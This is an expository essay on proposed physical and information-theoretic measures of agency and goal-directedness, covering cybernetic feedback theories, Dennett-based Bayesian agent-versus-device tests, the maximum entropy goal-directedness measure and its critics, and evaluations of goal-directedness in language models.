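# Can agency be measured? Physical and information-theoretic tests for telling agents from mechanisms

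## What a measure of agency would have to measure

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely undergo what happens. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in human beings. Biologists, roboticists and physicists also apply the word to animals, single cells, robots and computer programs. For them, an agent is roughly a system that acts towards goals. What else a system needs to count as an agent is disputed. Since the 1940s, researchers have proposed tests meant to settle the matter by calculation or experiment. These tests use a record of what a system does, or a description of how it works, to determine whether it is an agent or to what degree.

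The need for such a test comes from a puzzle about physics. A stone that falls into a pond sinks, while a bacterium in the same pond swims towards sugar. The same laws govern both, yet people say that only the bacterium does anything. Biehl (2018) states the puzzle more generally in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. If the laws of physics determine everything, an agent does not seem to make anything happen, and those laws are the same whether or not a volume of space contains a human. Still, volumes with humans in them differ from those without. Biehl remarks that they are much more dangerous, but what the difference consists in is an open question.

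*Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball 2023) distinguishes agents from mechanisms by what is needed to predict their behavior. If a cannonball and a pigeon are dropped from a tower, Newton's laws are enough to predict the cannonball's path. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but to predict even that it will not plummet, we have to assume it has the goal of staying off the ground. This example shows only that goals are useful to a predictor who does not know the state of every cell in the pigeon.

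Any proposed measure of agency can be checked against four systems: a falling stone, a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards food, and a program with fixed rules, such as one that steers a small robot through a maze by always keeping a wall on its right. The thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. A bacterium such as *E. coli* senses only whether the concentration of food around it is rising or falling as it moves, not where the food is. By changing how often its flagella reverse their rotation, it drifts, on average, towards higher concentrations. Hardly anyone thinks the stone is an agent. People who grant agency to anything as simple as a bacterium usually use it as their example of a minimal agent, although Ball reports that the predominant tendency in biology is to do without the notion of agency altogether. Opinions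 differ on the thermostat and the program.

### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, was an early and influential attempt to make purpose testable. It grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, counts the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

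The three considered only what goes into an object and what comes out, and deliberately ignored its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive otherwise, as with a thrown object or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague. Their account therefore depends mainly on the next step, negative feedback, in which the object's present distance from the goal controls what it does next. A torpedo that homes in on its target works this way, but a clock does not, because its movement is orderly without being directed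 to a final condition. A frog striking at a fly is a borderline case, because the strike is over before any signal from the fly could correct it.

By this scheme the stone is passive, and the bacterium belongs with the amoeba, which the essay classes as following its source by feedback without predicting where the source will go. Rosenblueth and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but their definitions classify one in a way that depends, awkwardly, on whether the heater is counted as part of the system. The thermostat and heater together supply their own energy and correct their own error, so the pair is active, purposeful and governed by feedback. The thermostat alone only controls energy that stays outside it, which is how they describe the soaring bird, so it is passive and has no purpose. The robot in the maze program corrects its distance from the wall, so on these definitions the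 wall is its goal. The programmer cared about the exit, but no signal from the exit ever modifies the robot's path.

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 essay's definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) observed that a perfectly static object "behaves", as the essay defines it, as long as other things move around it. He also noted that the essay never defines "correlation", and he took it to mean only standing in some mutual relation. On that reading, a stone at rest on the bottom of the pond has reached a final condition too, and only the requirement of an energy source keeps it from counting as purposeful. He also did not see how anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

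Two of the three, Rosenblueth and Wiener, replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their paper. Their best-known example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls drive it. Perhaps it makes no difference to the analysis of the car's path, but someone who wanted the man dead fitted the sensors, which is essentially Taylor's point.

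Later versions of the feedback idea dropped the energy requirement and ran into worse trouble. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers a marble in a bowl. It returns to the bottom from many starting points and despite many disturbances, which is what these theories require of a goal-directed system, but nobody thinks the marble has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system, and Bedau goes through the possible readings of this. If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature qualifies. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If the two forces must also work in coordination, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so does the system of kidneys and muscles that holds mammalian blood at about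 90% water, which is as good an example of goal-directedness as any in physiology. Nagel's final version requires that the system's own structure, and not the laws of nature alone, bring about the balance of forces. The marble meets that requirement too, because the balance would disappear if the bowl were shattered.

Bedau concludes that the attempt to be quantitative, descriptive and value-free is at fault. If he is right, no measure of agency can work, but his counterexamples show only that a tendency to return to a state is not enough for agency. The 1943 scheme already excludes the marble, because the marble supplies none of the energy for its return, but this criterion also excludes the soaring bird.

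### Individuality, asymmetry, normativity

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), the most cited attempt to say what else is necessary, also uses the example of the bird. It starts by noting that existing definitions are too loose. A standard AI textbook, for instance, defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. The paper proposes three conditions for agency that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

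Individuality means that the system itself determines what belongs to it. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them for convenience. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, that observer would be another agent whose boundary needed explaining, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it continually produces its own membrane and internal reactions, each of which would break down without the others.

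Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of its interactions with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two obvious ways of measuring it. They reject energy because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements, yet gliding is surely an action. They also reject statistics of influence, such as how well changes in the system predict later changes outside it, because these would be nearly the same for someone who falls off a cliff and someone who dives from it into the sea. Gravity and air dominate both descents, apart from a split second at the start.

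What they offer instead is modulation. Write *S* for the state of the agent, *E* for that of the environment, and *Q* for all the conditions that shape how the two affect each other:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)  and  d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

So far the two sides are on a par. The asymmetry enters when, over some interval *T*, the agent's state changes some of the conditions, *p*, that belong to *Q*:

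Δ*p* = *H*(*S*) during *T*

The diver's muscles do this at the cliff's edge. They exchange solid ground for free fall, and afterwards physics does the rest.

The third condition, normativity, is that the modulation can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A bacterium can fail by swimming the wrong way, because its continued existence depends on finding food, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The bacterium meets all three conditions, and two other cases from the paper show why all three are needed. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from a genuine individual, whose own body drives them, but they cannot succeed or fail by any norm. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual with a norm at stake, but the mother provides the warmth.

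The thermostat is not among those cases, because it meets at most one of the conditions. It modulates the heating, but a manufacturer decided what belongs to it and an owner decided what counts as the right temperature. The maze program also meets at most one. Both verdicts are inferred from the definition rather than stated in the paper, but the paper does say that people usually call robots agents only because they move as one piece and because a designer judges their performance. The paper does not require agents to be alive. Any network of processes that sustain one another could qualify, including patterns of neural activity or social habits. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still treats agency as organised autonomy, from the protocell to the human being.

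Barandiaran and colleagues hold that behaviour alone is a weak basis for such judgements and that one has to examine how the system is organised. Rosenblueth and colleagues took the opposite approach in 1943, leaving out the inside of the object on principle. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their account of asymmetry is incomplete. They base the three conditions on how people ordinarily talk about action, which is some evidence but would not persuade someone who thinks the way people ordinarily talk about thermostats is mistaken.

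### What "mere mechanism" can mean

People who refuse to call a thermostat or a program an agent tend to call it a mere mechanism. That phrase can mean at least three different things, and people arguing about machines often shift from one meaning to another.

(a) *A rule predicts the system better than a goal does.* Such a system is a device. A rule from inputs to outputs describes it, and mentioning a goal adds nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as a rational agent whenever that helps to predict it, relies on this distinction.

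(b) *Its rules are fixed, or someone could calculate its behaviour in advance.* Bacteria do not clearly count as mechanisms by this test, since their swimming, according to Ball, is not wholly predictable from the stimuli they receive. But unpredictability is not enough to show agency. A roulette wheel is also unpredictable, and the 1943 essay cites roulette as a machine that people designed precisely for purposelessness.

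(c) *Someone else set its goals.* Ball speaks of the "pseudo-agency" of a robot whose designer imposed its goal. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the idea to Kant: a knife has extrinsic purpose, given to it by its maker or user, while an organism directs its own activity towards its own growth and survival. Nahas objects that the 1943 essay models all purpose on artefacts and so cannot make this distinction.

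| System | (a) Does a rule predict it at least as well as a goal? | (b) Are its rules fixed, or its behaviour calculable? | (c) Did someone else set its goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Yes | Yes | It has no goal to set |
| Thermostat | For the switch, yes; for the room, arguably not | Yes | Yes, the owner |
| Bacterium | Disputed | In part | No, unless natural selection counts |
| Fixed-rule program | Depends on the program | Its rules are fixed | Yes, the programmer |

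The thermostat's entry is split because its status in sense (a) depends on what the observer can see. Someone who can see the thermometer and the switch needs only the rule "on below 20 degrees", and learns nothing more from knowing that the goal is a room at 20 degrees. Someone who can see only the weather outside and the temperature inside finds that the room stays near 20 degrees through frost and open windows. To predict this from a rule, they would have to know about the heater, the insulation and the wiring, but they can predict it at once from the goal. For this second observer, the thermostat is more than a mere mechanism in sense (a), though it is still one in senses (b) and (c). If it is given a chip that learns when people are at home, its rules are no longer fixed, but its goal is still the owner's.

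The bacterium's last entry is open to dispute. Nahas recounts that the biologist Ernst Mayr explained the goal-directedness of organisms by a genetic program that natural selection had written. Anyone who denies that machines are agents because of where their goals came from has to explain why getting goals from a programmer disqualifies a system when getting them from natural selection does not.

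### Information and intervention

Many of the proposed measures count in bits, and a few definitions go a long way. The *entropy* of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and one with two heads has none.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. Suppose a room is cold half the time, and the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it isn't. You can infer the state of the room from the state of the heater, so the two share 1 bit. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, they share 0.53 bits. If the sensor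 is broken and the heater goes on and off at random, they share 0 bits.

*Conditional mutual information*, *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*), is the information that *X* and *Y* share once *Z* is known. Suppose the heaters in two flats come on exactly when it is cold outside, which happens on half of all nights. The state of each heater gives 1 bit of information about the other, but 0 bits once the weather is known, because the weather determines both. Conditioning can also reveal a connection. Suppose a staircase lamp is lit when its two switches are in different positions, and each switch is set by a coin toss. The position of one switch gives no information about the lamp unless the position of the other is known, in which case it gives 1 bit. Measures of autonomy use conditioning to separate the influence of a system's own past from that of its surroundings.

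All of these quantities measure how variables vary together. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside to see what changes as a result. If someone switches on the heater in one flat by hand, the heater in the other flat does not respond, even though the two heaters shared one bit of information.

The opposite error, missing an influence that exists, matters more for agency. If the thermostat works perfectly, turning the heater on during cold nights and off during mild ones, the room is always at the right temperature. A variable that never changes has zero entropy and can share no information with anything, so a researcher who only watched would find no statistical connection between the heater and the room's temperature. If a coin toss controls the heater instead, and cold and mild nights are equally common, the room is too cold a quarter of the time, right half of the time and too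 hot a quarter of the time. Its temperature then has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing the heater's state reduces this to 1 bit, so the heater transmits half a bit to the room, or a whole bit if the weather is also known. Systems with goals typically hold something steady, and the better they do it, the less of their influence shows up in passive records.

Intervention can also distinguish the diver on the cliff from the person who slips. If we drained the sea and both people could see that it was empty, the diver would stay where he is, but the person who slips would still fall.

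### What to ask of a measure

A measure should get the clear cases right. The stone, the marble and the pendulum should score at or near zero, and the bacterium should score higher. The dive and the fall, or a deliberate movement and a tremor, should score differently even in the same body, so the measure has to apply to episodes of behaviour as well as to kinds of object. The thermostat and the program should not be used to tune the measure, because their status is in question. Nagel's successive conditions, each added to deal with the last counterexample, show how little one learns from a test that has been adjusted until it gives the expected answers.

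The measure should also be computable from data that someone could collect. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that statistical measures of influence typically assume that a system's statistics stay constant over time and that its parts interact almost linearly. Living systems may not meet either assumption. Telling dives from falls this way would also require a large sample of nearly identical plunges. Their own definition instead requires thorough knowledge of the system's organisation, and it gives only a yes or no answer.

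Finally, the result should not depend on the investigator's arbitrary choices. The 1943 scheme gives opposite results for the thermostat depending on whether the heater counts as part of it. The choice of variables can matter as much. If the investigator records the room temperature only as "right" or "not right", a good thermostat leaves no information to measure, but recording it in hundredths of a degree reveals small swings that follow the heater closely. The choice of goal can also affect the result. Bedau rejects the view that a system is goal-directed only relative to somebody's interest in it, arguing that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal.

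These demands are in tension. Biehl goes furthest to keep the investigator's choices out. He works in small artificial universes where the same law holds everywhere, and defines an entity as a pattern spread over space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable, so nobody has to draw its boundary by hand. But the calculation is unfeasible for large systems without heavy approximation, and soap bubbles qualify as entities along with organisms. Biehl does not define goals, which might distinguish the two.

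## Does a goal predict the behaviour better than a rule?

Biehl's entities have no goals, and it is hard to see where in a pattern of cells anyone would look for one. Dennett's intentional stance makes that search unnecessary, because a goal need only help someone to predict what a thing will do. Whoever takes this stance works out what the thing ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. The alternative is the *physical stance*, which means working from the laws of physics and from what the thing consists of. (There is also a design stance, in which people predict that an alarm clock will ring because clockmakers build alarm clocks to ring, but the formal tests leave it out.)

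*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's cases: a falling stone, a thermostat and a computer that plays games. Newton's laws directly predict the stone's path, whereas a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why that path is a parabola and not some other curve. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, heat" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the computer, the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network is a fixed function from board positions to moves. Writing it out as a rule would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. A system can therefore be entirely reactive, with rules that never change, and still be easier to predict from a goal.

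### A contest between rules and goals

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. The system being tested receives an input and returns an output at each time step, and the record of inputs and outputs is the only evidence. The calculation compares how well two kinds of hypothesis predict the outputs. A device hypothesis *d* is a rule that gives the probability of the next output from the record so far. An agent hypothesis consists of a utility function *u*, which scores what happens, and a planner, which finds the action that leads to the highest total score. Since real agents make mistakes, the planner takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over the possible values of ε.

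Nobody knows beforehand which rule or which goal is the right one, so each side enters as a mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions of all its members. If *x* is the record of inputs, *y* the record of outputs and π*ᵤ* the policy of an agent with utility function *u*, the mixtures are:

*M*(device) = Σ *w_d* · *d*(*y*|*x*)  and  *M*(agent) = Σ *w_u* · π*ᵤ*(*y*|*x*)

The two mixtures start with equal probability, one half each. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

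*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*(agent) / [*M*(agent) + *M*(device)]

The test world is a grid in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons. There are four possible goals, one for each balloon. A rule can depend only on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell directly ahead of it. This gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules.

The device mixture has to learn what the triangle does in each situation. On the first visit to a situation, it gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle turns left each time, the probability of left rises to 2/5 on the second visit and 1/2 on the third. So a path that keeps returning to the same few situations soon becomes easy to predict. The agent mixture has to learn which balloon the triangle is heading for and how often it errs. Suppose the triangle makes twenty moves in a row, and each is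 the single best move towards the red balloon. The agent mixture gives that path a probability of at least 1/84, while a triangle moving at random would produce it about once in a trillion tries.

Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, which are minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gave to the whole path. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring mixture by about 2.7.

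| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Switching goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, with an agent model that cannot switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
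| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

(For the wall-following path the paper also gives a log posterior of 17.24, which does not fit the gap of 25.46 between the two likelihoods. Either figure leaves the agent hypothesis with a negligible probability.)

Most of these results agree with what an onlooker would say, but the odds measure confidence that something is an agent, not how much agency it has. The odds in favour of an agent are about 900 to 1 when the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, and about 100,000 to 1 when it blunders towards the blue one. The second figure is higher because the blundering path is longer and so supplies more evidence.

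Both mixtures predict the random path worse than a model that gives every move a probability of 1/4, which would have scored 138.63. Bayes' rule still gives a 92% probability that the random mover is a device, because it divides all the probability between two descriptions, both of them bad.

The path with the change of goal shows how much the result depends on what the investigator assumes an agent can do. Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals with probability 1/(*t*+1) at step *t*, so switches become less likely over time. The test clearly classifies the path as an agent's with this allowance and as a device's without it.

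### Which rules and goals to allow

A short list of candidate rules and goals is arbitrary. The obvious fix is to include every rule and goal that a computer could calculate. Orseau and colleagues consider doing this with a universal prior, an idea from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. This prior gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that expresses it, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

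A planner is also a program, so a device description can include one. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to write down a planner and 20 bits to write down the goal of winning at Go. Describing the Go player as an agent takes 20 bits, because the agent hypothesis already includes the planner. Describing it as a device takes about 1,020 bits, because "run this planner on this goal" is a rule from inputs to outputs. The extra 1,000 bits are the same for every goal and every length of record, so the device description is never longer by more than that. The difference also depends on the programming language, and it almost vanishes in a language with a built-in command for planning. With a universal prior, the line between agents and devices therefore depends partly on the choice of language.

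The speed prior is an alternative that also penalises hypotheses for their computation time. Planning is slow, so a device that plans is now penalised at every step, which makes the rewriting trick harder to use. But the agent hypothesis is still not penalised for the time its planning takes. Rules can also be rewritten as goals, such as the goal of following the rule, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising goals twice as heavily, with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). They offer this only as an example, and Dennett's idea does not determine how large the penalty should be. The grid-world results do not depend on this penalty, since those experiments used neither prior.

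### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares the predictions that follow from a goal with random guessing instead of with a rule. The measure requires a causal model of the situation, in which the investigator marks one or more variables as decisions and proposes a utility function *U* that those decisions might serve.

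A goal alone does not predict behaviour, because an agent may be good or bad at reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each, they take the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. From this family, Π*ᵤ*, they choose the policy π′ that best predicts the real policy π:

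MEG*ᵤ*(π) = max over π′ in Π*ᵤ* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(*D* | Pa_D) − log 1/|*D*| ) ]

Here *D* is a decision, Pa_D is what the decision directly depends on, and |*D*| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its real policy. The score is how much the log probability of the system's choices improves when the guesser knows the goal.

Their own example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies to the left or to the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and makes one move. The family of predictions contains one policy for each success rate *q*, which moves towards the cheese with probability *q*. The best prediction sets *q* to the mouse's true rate. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the prediction is certain, random guessing is right half the time, and the score is 1 bit. If it moves towards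 the cheese 75% of the time, the score is

1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues themselves work out the case of 80%, which comes to 0.28 bits. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. They mention that anyone who dislikes this can give such cases a minus sign.

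In this example the score equals the mutual information between the position of the cheese and the move, but the two quantities can differ. Suppose someone disconnects a heater from its thermostat. The switch still goes on exactly when the room is cold, so it still shares 1 bit of information with the temperature, but it no longer affects the room. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect (Proposition 3.3), so the disconnected switch scores 0 for keeping the room warm. They also prove that doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them leaves the score unchanged, which matters because utilities have no natural unit.

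They tried the measure on CliffWorld, a small grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 21.4 when it was two squares and 16.8 when it was three. They explain the decline by saying that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, although the score rose slightly, to 18.9, when the goal was four squares. In another experiment, a policy that took a random action one time in ten scored only 2.4. This is probably because the measure models agents as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy acted at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume that errors are equally likely however serious they are, so the two tests could disagree about the same agent that makes mistakes.

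### The mouse without cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), criticises this measure using variations on the mouse example. They argue that if the cheese is removed, no strategy for obtaining it is better than any other. Random wandering is then indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese, so any agent would count as directed towards anything outside its influence. Random behaviour is also as good as the best behaviour if the mouse is replaced with a stone that cannot move, or if the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

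When the cheese is missing, no move affects whether the mouse obtains any, so the score is 0 by Proposition 3.3. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this score but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. The measure reports an amount of evidence, and behaviour in a grid without cheese gives no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. Their objection would be a problem only if the measure reported each score as a fraction of the maximum. They concede that the proposition may also handle the immovable stone.

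MacDermott and colleagues say "maybe" about the black hole, because the answer depends on how one formalises the case. The proposition as stated covers utilities that are not causally downstream of any decision, and someone could draw an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate even though the fate is always the same. But the proof works by showing that all policies achieve the same expected utility, which leaves random guessing as the only prediction in the family. That holds for the black hole with or without the arrow, so the score is 0. The doubt is better founded when the utility function is unspecified, because the method then searches a whole class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. If the model records which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always goes left will score highly for wanting to enter from the right-hand edge.

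A falling stone is a harder case for the measure than one that cannot move, because its score depends on which options the investigator lists. Suppose the investigator models its motion as a choice between going up, going down and staying put. The stone always goes down, which is the single best option for the goal of getting lower, so the formula gives it the full score of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It scores 0 only if the investigator lists down as its sole option. The measure provides no way to determine which options a system really has.

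Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection is that the score cannot distinguish between goals that predict the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece or any piece, might want it now or later, or might only want to stop being hungry. In a corridor with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same move and score 1 bit. Proposition 3.3 does not separate them, because the mouse can affect every one of them. The problem is more general, since a theorem in the original paper shows that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through intermediate steps, the system scores at least as highly for the steps as for the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues welcome this result because it means that an agent with plans for next week will already show signs of them tomorrow, but it also means that the score does not distinguish means from ends.

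They concede much of this. The choice of variables strongly affects the score, and in the extreme case every deterministic policy is perfectly directed towards its own actions, so they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. They propose treating the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides. An experimenter can tell some of the rival goals apart by changing the situation, for example by offering olives to a hungry mouse. The measure on its own covers only the situations in which the system has been observed. Causal tests go further by examining how a system adapts when the effects of its actions change.

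Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, and that a score only describes how well someone's model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues had already called their probability subjective and their definition of agency relative. The two groups disagree partly about whether this dependence on the observer is a defect. A score that depends on the observer can still be right or wrong, because anyone who uses the same variables and the same list of goals will get the same number. This doesn't settle the wider question of whether agency itself depends on how a system is described.

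Another example has two mice that move at the same time, each taking the other's decision into account. The causal diagram contains a loop, so the ordinary method of calculating probabilities from it no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits where the measure can be used, but it isn't an objection to the idea behind it.

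### Unable or unwilling?

A low score has two possible causes. The system may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing the goal and lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two in language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they divide performance by capability:

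GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full use of capabilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts and test each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times with an instrument whose typical error is 10% of the height. One of the separate tests only requires the model to report the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues take the errors from that test and simulate, 10,000 times, which two blocks a model with such errors would pick. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated model reaches 16.2 cm and the real one reaches 15.9 cm, the score is the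 real model's gain over random picking divided by the simulated model's gain, which is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75.

In March and April 2025 they tested eight models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. In the other tasks, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, do the same while a fifth of their actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them, and do it without knowing the heights in advance.

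Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Several models reached it when they only had to reason about known block heights, but none clearly did when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its measuring skill allowed.

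Long conversations can make language models perform worse, which might have explained the gap. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they organised the task themselves. The models also ranked roughly the same across tasks, as one would expect if the score measures a lasting property of the model. But the method assumes that a short test brings out a model's full ability, and it covers only the goal stated in the instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring for that reason, and it might score as highly goal-directed if the goal tested were "finish quickly". Newer generations have since replaced all eight models, so the scores are no guide to current ones.

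Behaviour alone also cannot show whether a system is ignoring its goal or is mistaken about where the goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined the model's internals as well as its behaviour. They studied only GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from 2025 that is much less capable than OpenAI's newest ones. Unlike most of the models in the 2025 tests, it reasons at some length before each move. It had to walk to a goal square in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and it could see the whole grid as text.

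The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than the layout. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learnt from games to associate keys with progress. "Reach the goal square" is therefore only nearly the right description of the model's behaviour, which is the kind of case we would expect from Rajcic and Søgaard's point about grain.

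To find out where the model represented the goal, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from the model's internal activity. The probes decoded a rough map of the grid, which had about 70% of cells correct and placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two cells from their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the failures came from the model's inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

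This inference is weaker than it looks. A move that is wrong on one grid will sometimes be right by chance on a slightly shifted one. And if the model chose its moves using the decoded map, the map should predict them better than the real grid does, but in nearly all conditions it predicted them worse (90.1% against 97.3% on the smallest grids). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the map predicted the moves better than the real grid did, though with more candidates more moves can count as correct. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when they altered all layers at once, so they do not claim to have found the cause of its behaviour.

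Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the networks' raw weights could not tell the tasks apart better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not encode goals directly. Arghal and colleagues instead probed a network's activity as it ran, and found a clear trace of the goal's position. Finding this trace does not by itself show that the network wants to reach the goal.

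### The thermostat and the wall-follower

Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, although they did not run one through their calculation. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives it the maximum score. If half of all nights are cold, and the thermostat heats on those nights and no others, its switch scores 1 bit for keeping the room at the right temperature, the same as the mouse that never misses the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but the result follows from their formula. A rule describes the thermostat as briefly as a goal does, but this does not lower its score, because the formula compares the goal only with random guessing.

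A bacterium would score far less per decision. Suppose it keeps swimming straight 90% of the time when food concentration is rising and 70% of the time when it is falling, and both happen equally often. It then does the right thing 60% of the time, which is worth 0.03 bits per decision. The measure adds up the evidence from all decisions, so a bacterium would need about 35 of them to match one night of the thermostat. Comparing totals between systems is therefore not very informative unless they have made the same number of decisions.

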